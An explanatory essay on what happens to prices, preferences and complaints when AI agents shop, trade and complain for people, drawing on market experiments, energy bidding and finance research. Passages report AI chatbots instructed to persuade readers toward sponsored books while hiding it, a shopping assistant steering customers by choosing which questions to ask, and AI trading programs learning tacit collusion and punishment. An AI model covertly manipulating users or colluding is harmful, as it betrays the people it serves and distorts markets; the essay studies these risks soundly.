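Every agent in that market used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The company also ran three other markets in parallel with the same people and goods, but nobody carried out the deals the agents made there. In two of these markets, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

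People with Haiku, the weaker agent, completed about two fewer deals on average than people with Opus. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

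The evidence that people lost money is stronger than the evidence that they didn't notice. A group of 28 is too small to reveal a modest preference, and people may have given little thought to deals they knew might not be the real ones. But Anthropic showed participants the results from all four markets before asking for a ranking, which gave them a much better chance to compare agents than customers normally get.

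Such a loss is an error that produces no signal. The owner knows that her bike sold for $38, but she would have to know about the sale at $65 to realise that anything had gone wrong. She doesn't, so she has no reason to complain or change agents, and the developer counts her as a satisfied customer. The buyer won't complain either, because the buyer's agent got a bargain. Even if the same thing happened to thousands of sellers, the developer would feel no pressure to improve the agent.

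People who shop for themselves also overpay without knowing it, but they see other prices as they look through listings. If an agent does the looking, the shopper may see only the price she paid. The participants also could not have made up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain harder, because aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

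Published comparisons could supply some of the missing signal, much as consumer magazines do for washing machines. If Visa's results lead even a minority of customers to switch, developers of bad agents will lose business. But Visa could score the agents because it wrote the customers' requirements itself, and Anthropic could measure the losses because it ran the same market four times. A household that wanted to check its own agent would have to send a second one to the same shops, and few people would do that to save two or three pounds.

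## Can an agent pass on what its principal wants?

A second agent could have told the bike's owner that she had sold too cheaply, because everyone who sells a bike wants a higher price. It would be less help to someone choosing a sofa, who may be unable to say what she wants or may not know until she has sat on a few.

Tacit knowledge is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but can't put into words. Someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational* applies the idea to markets, with examples such as a shopkeeper's hunch about how much to stock. Buyers have tacit knowledge too, such as how a comfortable chair feels.

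Some economists go further and claim that people partly discover their preferences by choosing. Someone sets out to buy a grey sofa, sees a green one, and finds that she would pay £100 more for it. She could not have told an agent this beforehand, however good its questions were, because she did not yet have that preference.

### The case against trade between agents

*When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies*, an April 2026 Mises Wire article, builds on both ideas. A woman who pays $12 for something instead of walking to a competitor reveals what the walk is worth to her. The article argues that agents reveal no such preferences. The buyer's agent has a formula for budget, quality and delivery, the seller's agent has one for margins and capacity, and they settle on a price that satisfies both. That price adds no information to what the two formulas already implied. Sellers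 then learn to score well on the buyers' formulas without improving their goods, and the agents keep using the same formulas. The article concludes that such an economy is closer to central planning than to a market.

This is a version of the strong claim, since prices that discover nothing can't correct much. But it assumes that somebody already knew what many separate formulas imply together. A seller learns something new from a price that reflects a million households' spending limits, even if every household fixed its limit that morning. Hayek's can maker also follows something close to a rule when he switches metals because tin has become more expensive.

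The comparison with central planning fails for a similar reason, because agents pursue the separate goals of their principals instead of one set of goals for everyone. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) applies to AI the objection Mises made in 1920, that a planner has no real prices to work with unless people bid for things. That is a good objection to a planner, but agents acting for different people do bid against one another.

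The example of the woman with the $12 purchase is harder to answer. An agent told to find the lowest price would have bought from the competitor, and nobody, including her, would have learned that she would rather pay more than walk there. Trade between agents can still reveal what is scarce, but it is worse at revealing what people want, at least if the agents' goals are fixed.

Those goals are less fixed than the article assumes. A household can change its instructions at any time, and an agent built on a language model can ask the household to clarify them. But an agent's purchases can also change when the household has changed nothing, as they did in ACES when Google updated its model.

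The article's main evidence is digital advertising, where programs have bought and sold space for over a decade. It puts losses from fraud at more than $41.4 billion in 2025, and at 20 to 30 per cent of spending. These figures are inconsistent with its description of a trillion-dollar market, of which $41.4 billion would be about 4 per cent.

Even the lower figure is a lot of fraud, but advertisers are in an unusual position. They want human attention but can't see it, so they pay for clicks, which a program can fake. A household that orders rice can see whether it arrived. The comparison with advertising works better for goods that buyers can't judge even after using them, such as vitamin pills, which people are not very good at buying either.

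Human buyers often don't bother to notice when a measure has gone bad and change their minds, although the article also assumes they will. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on households that had agreed to use less electricity at peak times. Households with fully automated systems cut their use five times as much as those that had to do anything themselves, and an app made no difference if people still had to act. People surely pay more attention to buying a sofa than to their electricity use. But for many routine purchases, a person without an agent just buys whatever she bought last time.

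### Thermostats that bid

A different view of delegation had appeared a month before the Mises Wire article. In *Markets, agency, and trust* (March 2026), the philosopher Brennan McDavid, the economist Lynne Kiesling and the engineer David Chassin treat a person and her AI agent as a single market participant, which they call a "super agent". Explaining the paper on her blog, Knowledge Problem, Kiesling writes that AI doesn't solve Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge but moves it into the relation between the agent and its principal. The principal puts some of what she knows into her settings, and the model infers some more. The rest comes out only when she sees what the agent has done and says, "That's not what I meant."

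Their example is a system called TESS, in which household devices trade electricity. Arlt, Chassin and Kiesling (2021), in *Opening Up Transactive Systems*, describe how it works:

1. The owner chooses settings, such as a temperature and how much she cares about comfort compared with cost.
2. Sensors measure the state of each device, and software acting for the home turns the measurements and settings into bids.
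3. Every five minutes, the market operator collects all bids and offers and finds the price at which supply equals demand.
4. Devices that bid at least that price run, and the others wait.
5. The owner notices that the house is too warm, or doesn't, and changes her settings or leaves them alone.

An earlier trial on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State used this formula for heating and cooling:

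*b* = *m* + *k* × *v* × (*T* − *T*ₛ) / |*T*ₗ − *T*ₛ|

For an air conditioner, *b* is the bid, *m* the average price over the past day, *v* a measure of how much the price varied, *T* the room's temperature, *T*ₛ the temperature the owner wants, *T*ₗ the limit she has set, and *k* the weight she puts on comfort. Suppose *m* is 10 cents, *v* is 4 cents, and two neighbours both want 22 degrees with a limit of 26, but their rooms are at 24. The neighbour with a *k* of 1 bids 12 cents and the one with a *k* of 2 bids 14. If the price is 13 cents, only the second air conditioner runs. The first starts when its room reaches 25 degrees, which raises its bid to 13.

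The price therefore responds to what people want while they are thinking about something else. But it reflects those wants only as accurately as the formula does, and in the Olympic trial the engineers chose the formula. Arlt and colleagues point out that its bids ranked devices by priority and may not have matched what customers would have paid. A customer who was too hot could override the thermostat, but this took her device out of the market until the override ended. The market lost a flexible customer and got no sign that the formula had undervalued her comfort.

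*Multi-scale Transactive Control In Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (2017), Chassin's dissertation, mentions that owners can also object by changing how their device bids. This is the better correction, because the owner's new preference can affect the price within minutes. TESS is meant to make such changes easier. It lets manufacturers and other developers write their own bidding formulas, and gives owners more control over settings such as how much charge a battery keeps in reserve.

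*GISMo lab's innovative plan to make electricity cheaper, greener and more reliable* (Hickok, 2022) quotes Chassin calling the resulting price "demonstrably the efficient price". That is true only if the bids reflect what owners would pay, and ensuring that they do is the hard part. There is little field evidence so far. The first residential test covered four homes in Colorado. The Department of Energy's *Post Road Foundation Connected Communities Project* (2024) lists a larger test with partners in New Hampshire and Maine, which runs until July 2027.

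The process also depends on the owner acting at step 5. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which some households turned on a feature that cut their air conditioning when electricity was most expensive. Their homes became warmer than they preferred, but they rarely overrode it. The researchers infer that people were willing to be slightly uncomfortable to save money. Bailey and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, that people put up with things that take effort to change. The market receives the same feedback whether an owner is content with the setting or hasn't got round to changing it.

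Treating person and agent as one participant also hides other interests that may influence the agent. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when an agent also serves their aims. If a utility paid a thermostat maker to ship its devices with a low *k*, many owners would never change it, and their bids would partly reflect what the utility wanted.

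Thermostats are an easy case because the owner trades off two things and can feel a mistake. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point by comparing people who sell houses with people who buy them. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, so her agent has little to learn. A buyer may care about schools, the commute, the layout and dozens of other things, and small errors in describing them can add up.

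### Asking people what they want

Shahidi and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic, because AI makes it much easier to find out what people prefer. Older recommendation systems learn from clicks and purchases within one domain, so Netflix's can suggest shows but not furniture. An agent can use anything its principal says. It might also notice patterns she has never mentioned, such as that every house she likes is near a park and has large windows. This would help with tacit knowledge, and if the agent asked her about the pattern, she might discover a preference she didn't know she had.

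Agents could give manufacturers richer signals than sales do. A sale shows which of the available products someone preferred at the price, but not what they wanted and couldn't find. Agents could report, for example, that 5,000 people had looked for a quiet washing machine that fits under a low worktop. Clicks are becoming a less useful signal because agents can click on adverts too.

But people can say they want something without giving anything up for it. They say on questionnaires that they want salad and then buy crisps, and the purchase is better evidence of what they will eat, though not of what they would like to eat. Sellers could also use detailed knowledge of someone's wants to charge her more, so Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold some of it.

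An agent can also influence what its principal gets by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that favours a product only in this way. Suppose a platform earns a commission on a heavy laptop with a long battery life. Its assistant asks whether battery life matters, and the customer truthfully says yes. It never asks about weight, which matters more to her. She gets the heavy laptop even if the software that makes the final recommendation has no information about the commission and follows her answers faithfully. The test used simulated shoppers, so it shows how the method works but not how often it would mislead people.

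### How well do agents guess?

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that when agents misjudge what their principals want, the effects on prices cancel out if each buyer is small and the agents err independently and without an overall bias. If one agent buys too much tea and another too much coffee, the price of tea hardly changes. If they all buy too much coffee, prices no longer reflect how much people want each drink.

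In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 American users, who already followed both pages in each pair. Compared with picking at random, the model favoured popular pages. The effect was small, at 0.21 standard deviations when the model had no information about the user. It fell to 0.08 when the model had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. But the model narrowed the range of topics more with this information than without it.

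In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. A generic agent's picks were more mainstream than their own by 2.2 standard deviations. An agent given a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history made picks that were less mainstream than the person's own by 0.74 standard deviations, and these picks again covered a narrower range than the generic agent's. The agent with the summary seemed to rely too heavily on the tastes described in it.

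Matz and colleagues measured how popular and varied the picks were, not whether people would have enjoyed them. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared agents playing customers with human customers doing the same shopping tasks. The agents completed the tasks but chose different products from the humans. When they were free to buy nothing, they still put something in the basket in 76 of 80 sessions. A customer who leaves empty-handed tells a shop that its goods weren't good enough. Both studies date from 2025, and today's models probably guess better, but Visa's tests in 2026 also found agents buying when they should not have.

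### Books that readers did not set out to choose

An agent could also make its guesses about what its principal wants more accurate by changing what the principal wants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how easily a chatbot can redirect a choice. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

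| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book, % | Identified the promoted books, % |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

The last column is an accuracy score that counts people who noticed no bias as zero. Labels, the usual legal remedy for hidden advertising, did not significantly change what people picked.

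Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between those whom a chatbot had persuaded and those who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real interest in the books. It may also mean that many books would have suited these readers about equally well, or that nobody cared much, since most people preferred the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, which is roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book.

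The experiment ended before anyone had read anything, so it can't show whether readers' tastes changed. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no better than the others on average, yet they sold nearly three times as well with a persuasive chatbot as with a search page. A publisher who saw those sales would commission more books like the sponsored ones. The sales would still contain some information about what readers wanted, because nearly 40 per cent resisted the persuasion and presumably would have refused a book they disliked. Buyers in this position can reject a bad product, but the sponsor has much of the influence over which acceptable product they buy.

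Hayek's reply to Galbraith relied on buyers hearing many rival voices, but these participants heard only the chatbot's and made a single purchase. Outside the experiment, they would also have had reviews, friends and perhaps a rival assistant. A reader who hated the book might also trust the chatbot less next time.

Repeated choices could also make the problem worse. Matz and colleagues found that their agents flattened people's choices more when they chose items one after another than when they chose everything at once. If an agent learns its principal's taste from her history, and the agent made most of the choices in that history, it increasingly learns from its own choices. For example, if it has never played her any jazz, her history won't show that she likes jazz, so the agent has no reason to play her some.

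## Do share prices still carry information when algorithms and index funds trade?

Stock exchanges have let programs trade for decades, whereas agents that choose music are new. By 2018 algorithms accounted for more than half of the trading volume in American shares (Lee and Watts, *Tick Size Tolls*, 2018). Index funds, which buy shares without judging whether they are worth the price, have also grown enormously. Finance therefore has the longest record of what happens to prices when people hand trading over to algorithms and index funds.

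### What a share price corrects

Share prices help to correct where capital goes. Suppose a chain of gyms plans to sell new shares to pay for 50 more branches. Investors discover that people are cancelling their memberships, so they sell their shares and the price falls. The company now has to sell a larger stake to raise the same money, so it builds fewer gyms. If the price falls far enough, someone may buy the whole company and replace its managers.

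The managers can also learn from the price, but only if investors know something the managers don't. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, therefore separate information investors found themselves from information the firm had already disclosed. Both kinds help a price predict earnings. But if the gym company had announced the cancellations itself, its managers would learn nothing from the fall in the price.

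Index funds and algorithmic traders could each weaken this process. An index fund buys the shares in an index, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, usually in proportion to the companies' market values, and does no research on them. An algorithmic trader uses a program to decide when to place and cancel orders. Many such programs also do no research on firms but react to other people's orders, so they may profit from research that someone else paid for.

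### Somebody has to pay for research

Investors have to spend money to find out, for example, that a gym chain is losing members. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that share prices therefore can't contain everything that investors could discover. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any. But then prices would contain no research, and the first investor to do some could make a great deal of money. The market settles between these extremes, where prices are wrong often enough to pay for the research that keeps them from being worse.

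In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders can discover part of a share's return by paying a cost *c*, but nobody can know the rest in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price. They can't work out from it exactly what the others have discovered, because the number of shares for sale also varies at random, which the model calls noise. A high price might mean good news, or just that few shares are available.

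Traders take up research as long as it leaves them better off than relying on the price. Each new researcher makes the price more informative, which makes research less worthwhile for the next. In equilibrium, the two groups do equally well after the cost of research:

Var(*u* | price) / Var(*u* | research) = exp(2*ac*)

Here *u* is the return and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. The top of the fraction is the variance that remains for someone who knows only the price, and the bottom is what remains for someone who has done the research. If *a* × *c* is 0.1, the ratio is about 1.22, so traders who rely on the price face about 22 per cent more variance than those who do the research. Cheaper research brings the ratio closer to 1.

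Surprisingly, the amount of noise doesn't appear in the equation. More noise makes research more profitable, so more traders do it, until the price is exactly as informative as before.

A decline in research may reflect a fall in the trading profits that fund it. Suppose research funds share $10 million a year in trading profits, and each spends $1 million a year on research. Ten funds can cover their costs, but if the profits fall to $6 million, only six can.

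Whether prices become less informative depends on why the profits fell. If the missing $4 million used to come from careless investors who have moved their savings into index funds, their mistakes have gone too, and in Grossman and Stiglitz's model six funds would keep prices as informative as ten did. But if faster traders are taking the $4 million, careless investors are still making mistakes and fewer funds are looking for them.

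### Measuring what prices contain

Price informativeness is how well a share price predicts the firm's later earnings. Bai and colleagues estimate it by comparing firms in the same year:

*E*ₜ₊ₕ / *A*ₜ = constant + *b* × log(*M*ₜ / *A*ₜ) + *d* × (*E*ₜ / *A*ₜ) + sector + error

*M* is a firm's market value, *A* is its assets, *E* is its earnings before interest and tax, and *h* is the number of years ahead. The equation includes current earnings and the firm's sector so that information anyone could look up is not attributed to the price. Price informativeness in a given year is *b* multiplied by the standard deviation of log(*M*/*A*) across firms in that year.

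In the 1960s, a firm whose valuation was one standard deviation higher than that of an otherwise similar firm could expect to earn, on average, 4.1 cents more per dollar of its current assets five years later. In the 2000s, the average difference was 6.3 cents.

Share prices of non-financial firms in the S&P 500 became better at predicting earnings between 1960 and 2010. Based on fitted trend lines, their predictive power rose by about 60 per cent for earnings three years ahead and about 80 per cent for five years ahead, but only slightly for the next year's earnings.

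Most of the improvement came too early for algorithms to explain it. The five-year average had already reached 6.0 cents in the 1980s, long before high-speed trading became widespread. The result also depends on the method. *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (Bai, Philippon and Savov, 2013), an earlier version of the same paper, used share and bond prices to forecast earnings and found no improvement since 1960.

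Most companies did not share in the rise either. Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2020), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, applied the same measure to all listed non-financial firms in America. They separated the 500 largest from the rest, and "growth" firms, whose market value is high compared with the value in their accounts, from "value" firms, whose market value is low. Their fitted trends for earnings five years ahead, in cents per dollar of assets, are:

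| Type of firm | 1962 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Large growth firms | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Small growth firms | 5.4 | −0.4 |
| Large value firms | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Small value firms | 1.7 | −0.7 |

The figures slightly below zero come from fitting straight lines to the data. They mean that the price had more or less stopped helping to predict earnings. The price became a better predictor only for large growth firms.

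Bai and colleagues had noticed the decline outside the S&P 500, and thought it probably reflected a change in which firms were listed. Many younger, riskier companies had joined the market, and their earnings are hard to predict. Farboodi and colleagues tried to allow for such changes with a model of how investors use data, and concluded that the amount of information about most firms had stagnated. They suggest that investors concentrate on large growth firms because information about a large company is worth more. An investor who learns something about a small company can't buy many of its shares.

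That explanation does not depend on whether traders are human. Computers made it cheaper to analyse every company, but the growth in profit came mainly from analysing large ones.

### Programs that trade in seconds

High-frequency traders use algorithms to buy and sell shares very quickly, and hold them only briefly. Researchers usually can't tell which trades are theirs, but Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, used Nasdaq data that identified the trades of 26 high-frequency firms in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009. These firms accounted for about 42 per cent of trading volume in large stocks and 18 per cent in small ones.

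The researchers split each stock's price, second by second, into a lasting part and a temporary part. A lasting change suggests new information has arrived, while a temporary one is a pricing error, such as a dip while a pension fund sells a large holding. Overall, the high-frequency firms traded in the same direction as lasting changes and against the errors, including on the most volatile days. In large stocks, an unexpected $10,000 of net buying by these firms was associated with a lasting price rise of 0.0021 per cent, or about a fifth of a cent on a $100 share.

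The trading programs seem to have made prices more accurate over very short periods. But they only predicted price changes less than three or four seconds ahead, which is too short a time to affect a decision such as whether to build a gym. Brogaard and colleagues accept that if this information would have become public anyway, the benefit to society may be small or even negative.

### Trading on other people's research

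Fast trading could do more harm by making research less profitable. Suppose a fund spends $1 million to discover that the bakery chain is doing better than anyone thinks. It wants a million shares and buys a few hundred at a time to avoid pushing up the price. A program detects the steady buying and buys too. The price rises before the fund has finished, so part of the profit from its research goes to the program's owner. The price has moved in the right direction, perhaps sooner than it otherwise would have, but next year the fund may decide that the research isn't worth paying for.

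One way to test whether share prices still carry information is to measure how much of a company's earnings news was already in the price before the announcement. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, used the jump ratio, which divides the change in the share price around the announcement by the total change over roughly a month up to and including it. If a share rises 10 per cent over the month and 4 percentage points of that come with the announcement, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio of 0.7 would mean that investors had found out less beforehand.

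In 54,879 quarterly observations of American stocks, prices contained 9 to 13 per cent less information before earnings announcements for each standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading. This could be because algorithms trade more in companies whose earnings are hard to predict. Weller therefore used the rule that share prices move in steps of at least one cent. A cent is a smaller fraction of the price of an expensive share, and algorithms trade more when that fraction is small. But companies with expensive shares may also differ in other ways.

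Lee and Watts had a better test, a randomised experiment run by the American regulator. From October 2016 the regulator raised the minimum price step from one cent to five for about 1,200 smaller companies and left it unchanged for about 1,400 others. In the first group, a program trying to get ahead of a fund's order had to offer five cents more instead of one.

Algorithmic trading in the shares with the larger step fell by about 11 per cent. Prices before earnings announcements predicted the results better, and the jump ratio fell. Investors also looked up the companies' official filings more often in the run-up to announcements, which is fairly direct evidence of more research. Prices adjusted no more slowly after the announcements than they had before the experiment.

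But the larger step also widened the gap between buying and selling prices and reduced trading volume by about 18 per cent. Because it changed the market for everyone, the algorithms may not explain the whole improvement. This is still the strongest evidence that fast trading discourages research, because the companies that got the larger step were chosen at random.

Both results concern news that was only weeks from release. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) shows that a company's share price almost always jumps when it announces earnings, so investors rarely find out everything in advance. A delay of three weeks matters to a trader but makes little difference to a company planning a factory. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?*, a summary of research from the business school HEC, argues more generally that long-term information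 is more important for allocating resources. Its example is climate risk, which affects how fast investors move their money out of threatened industries.

*High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2019) looked at these longer periods. It used the measure from Bai and colleagues to compare prices in 18 markets before and after high-frequency trading arrived, which ranged from 2003 in the United States and Germany to 2009 in India. Prices became worse at predicting earnings, especially for more distant years. The decline was at least 48 per cent of a standard deviation for earnings two or more years ahead, and about 88 per cent for earnings five years ahead. Mutual funds also held portfolios closer to the market average, as one would expect if they knew less about individual firms.

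If that finding is right, high-frequency trading damages the information that matters most for investment. But its starting dates are estimates, based on when traders began cancelling many more orders or making much smaller trades. The five markets that had no high-frequency trading during the period were all in Asia, so other changes particular to those markets could have affected the comparison. There is fairly strong evidence that fast trading reduces research, but still little evidence that it sends capital to the wrong companies.

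### Funds that do no research

An index fund that owns the gym company's shares keeps holding them no matter how many members leave. If every investor did this, share prices would have no connection to earnings.

Sammon (2025), in *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness*, estimates that the growth of passive ownership over 30 years reduced the information in prices before earnings announcements by about a quarter of its average level. That is a large effect, but it equals only a sixth of the measure's standard deviation, so ordinary variation is much larger.

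Other investors can compensate for index funds, which don't respond to prices, by responding more strongly themselves. *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Valentin Haddad, Paul Huebner and Erik Loualiche, 2025) estimates that when the investors around them paid less attention to prices, American institutions traded more aggressively, but this made up for only about two thirds of the change. The paper also estimates that 20 years of growth in passive investing left demand for individual shares about 11 per cent less responsive to price. An underpriced share therefore attracts somewhat fewer buyers than it used to.

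Companies that switch between the Russell indexes of larger and smaller American firms offer another test. A slight difference in size can move a company from one index to the other, and index funds then have to change how much of it they own. Research on these switches found that more index ownership led to fewer Google searches, fewer views of company filings and fewer analysts' reports, but prices remained as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz would predict this result if six research funds could now keep prices as informative as ten once did.

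Index funds might even make share prices more informative. Buss and Sundaresan argue in *More Risk, More Information* that companies with many passive owners can raise money more cheaply, and so invest in riskier projects. Their earnings then vary more, which makes it more profitable for other investors to research these companies.

These results don't all agree, but none suggests that prices will soon stop reflecting earnings. Index funds probably delay the effect of some news on prices by a few weeks. If the funds grew so much that serious pricing errors went uncorrected, anyone who found one could make a lot of money by trading on it.

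### AI traders that hold back

Competition among researchers brings their discoveries into the price, and AI could weaken that competition. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $50 is worth $60. If each buys 1,000 shares, they push the price up to $59 and gain about $1,000 each. If each buys only 300, the price rises to $53 and they gain about $2,100 each. They earn more by holding back, but everyone else sees a price that is $7 too low instead of $1. Human traders would normally need an agreement to keep this up, because either of them could gain more by buying heavily while the other held back.

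*An Economy of AI Agents* describes simulations in which Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that AI traders can learn to hold back without any agreement. The programs learned by trial and error in a market where other people's random orders also moved the price. A program might place a large order, lose money through bad luck, and stop placing large orders, so it never learns that they are usually profitable. When all the programs do this, they trade cautiously and make unusually high profits.

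Dou and his colleagues also found that programs could sustain collusion by punishing one another. When a price move suggested that one program had traded too heavily, the others traded heavily too, which wiped out the profits for a while. This worked only when there was little random trading to obscure the cause of price moves. In either case, prices reflected less of the traders' information.

High profits would normally attract newcomers who trade more aggressively, but newcomers that train their programs in the same way may end up trading just as cautiously. Other simulations suggest that forcing such programs to experiment more makes them compete more. There is also some evidence of algorithmic collusion outside the laboratory, but it comes from German petrol stations rather than stock markets.

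Traders built on language models behave differently because the models were trained on text about markets. Thomas Henning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, tested them in a classic experiment with an asset whose true value the traders can calculate. Human participants bid the price far above that value until it crashes. The language models mostly kept the price near that value, and their strategies varied less than people's do.

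Models don't always produce such calm markets. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira told some models to invest according to a company's value and others to follow recent price movements. They did as instructed, and the simulated markets had both bubbles and periods when prices moved towards the true value. He warns that similar instructions could lead many agents to trade the same way at once. The experimenter gave these traders the facts about value, as Gode and Sunder did with their randomly bidding programs, so neither experiment tests whether AI would seek out those facts itself.

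### Do the traders have to be people?

Grossman and Stiglitz's argument does not require a human trader. A researcher in their model is anyone who pays to find something out, so a program that reads company accounts would qualify just as an analyst would. Bots have nearly matched professional forecasters on Metaculus, which suggests that AI can already do part of this work. If AI makes research cheaper, prices should become more informative in their model.

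That prediction could fail if investors settle for rough information. Gider and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which raw data becomes so cheap that investors stop paying for more accurate analysis, and prices become less informative. A thousand funds whose AI systems all read the same filings would still have no reason to disagree about the bakery chain. A fund that also counted customers in the chain's shops, using either a person or a camera, might know more.

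Share prices therefore seem to stay informative only if someone is paid to find facts and the rules let that person keep enough of the profit. Those who do the research need not invest their own money, since fund managers mostly invest other people's. The American experiment with five-cent price steps suggests that regulators can encourage research by changing trading rules, without deciding who may trade.

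But the facts investors can profit from are those about earnings, and earnings depend on what customers buy. Suppose millions of households switch to a different AI model, and its shopping agents choose another brand of fitness watch. A research fund that expects this sells the old brand's shares, the price falls, and the company cancels a new factory. Its earnings then drop, as the price predicted. By the measure that Bai and colleagues use, the price was highly informative, though nobody who wears a watch had changed their mind. A fund that tested both watches and found the old one better would lose money by buying its maker's shares, unless the households noticed too.

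## What happens to exit and voice when AI acts for customers and citizens?

A household that discovers its watch is worse than another brand's can respond with exit, by buying the other brand next time, or with voice, by complaining to the maker. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman asked how organisations find out that they are getting worse, and why only some recover.

### How an organisation learns that it is failing

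When customers or members exit, managers can't easily ignore the lost money, but they get little idea of what went wrong. People who use voice, for example by complaining, can identify the fault, but managers can ignore a complaint unless they think the person might leave. Citizens mostly have to rely on voice, since hardly anyone emigrates over a problem with a public service.

Exit corrects a firm only if enough customers leave for managers to notice and enough stay for the firm to survive. Hirschman therefore thought a firm needs a mixture of alert and inert customers. Managers learn of a fault when the alert customers leave early, and the inert ones keep paying, which gives the firm a "time and dollar cushion" while it repairs the fault. Managers also learn little from exit if every firm in an industry is equally bad, because each one gains its rivals' unhappy customers as fast as it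 loses its own.

Easy exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which served shippers badly in the 1960s even though lorries competed with it. The shippers who cared most about service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the customers who would have complained the most. Their departure did little harm to managers, because the government covered the losses, as Hungary's did for its state firms. If the shippers had been stuck with the railway, they might have forced it to improve.

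AI agents can make both leaving and complaining almost effortless. The mixture of alert and inert customers that Hirschman described exists because people differ in how attentive they are and how much trouble they will take, and agents could remove much of that difference.

### What an hour of effort reveals

Suppose a company has badly harmed 100 customers and mildly annoyed 900. If complaining takes an hour, perhaps half of the harmed customers and 1 per cent of the annoyed ones will do it. The company then receives 59 complaints, of which 50 (85 per cent) are serious, so a manager who reads one at random will probably find a serious problem.

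Now suppose everyone has an AI agent that writes complaints for free, and 90 per cent of the harmed customers and 60 per cent of the annoyed ones use it. The company receives 630 complaints, of which 90 (14 per cent) are serious. More harmed customers have complained, but each complaint is much weaker evidence of harm. If the staff can still investigate only 59 complaints and pick them at random, they will find about 8 serious ones instead of 50.

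The hour sorts people because someone who expects to gain little won't spend it. A customer who cares only about the money will write if

*p* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the complaint succeeds, *b* what success would be worth and *c* the cost of complaining. If the hour is worth £15 to her and a quarter of complaints succeed, she writes only if she could gain more than £60. When *c* is zero, she writes whenever she could gain anything at all. A flood of complaints also no longer limits itself. If the company becomes overwhelmed and *p* falls, people who have to spend an hour give up, but people with agents have no reason to. The overwhelmed contractors in Krishnan and Imas's simulation faced the same problem.

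But willingness to spend an hour complaining is a poor measure of harm. Complaining is harder for someone who has two jobs or writes English with difficulty, and in the example the hour it took deterred 50 badly harmed people. The company could replace the lost information by sorting complaints by their content. If its software recognised 90 per cent of the serious complaints and mistook 10 per cent of the minor ones for serious, staff would get 135 complaints to investigate, of which 81 would be serious, a better result than the hour produced. Because an agent can describe a late parcel as movingly as a lost pension, this depends on the complaints containing evidence that the company can check, such as a bank statement.

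### Complaints written with AI

The best evidence comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator that forwards them to banks, lenders and credit-reporting firms. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 of these complaints. Their statistical method attributed 1.5 per cent of the text to AI before ChatGPT existed, which must be error. The share rose to 15.3 per cent by August 2023, but only to 17.7 per cent a year later. Growth may appear to have slowed because text from newer models is harder to detect.

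People in areas with fewer graduates used AI slightly more (19.9 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent elsewhere). This is unusual for a new technology and fits the idea that AI helps people who find official letters hard to write.

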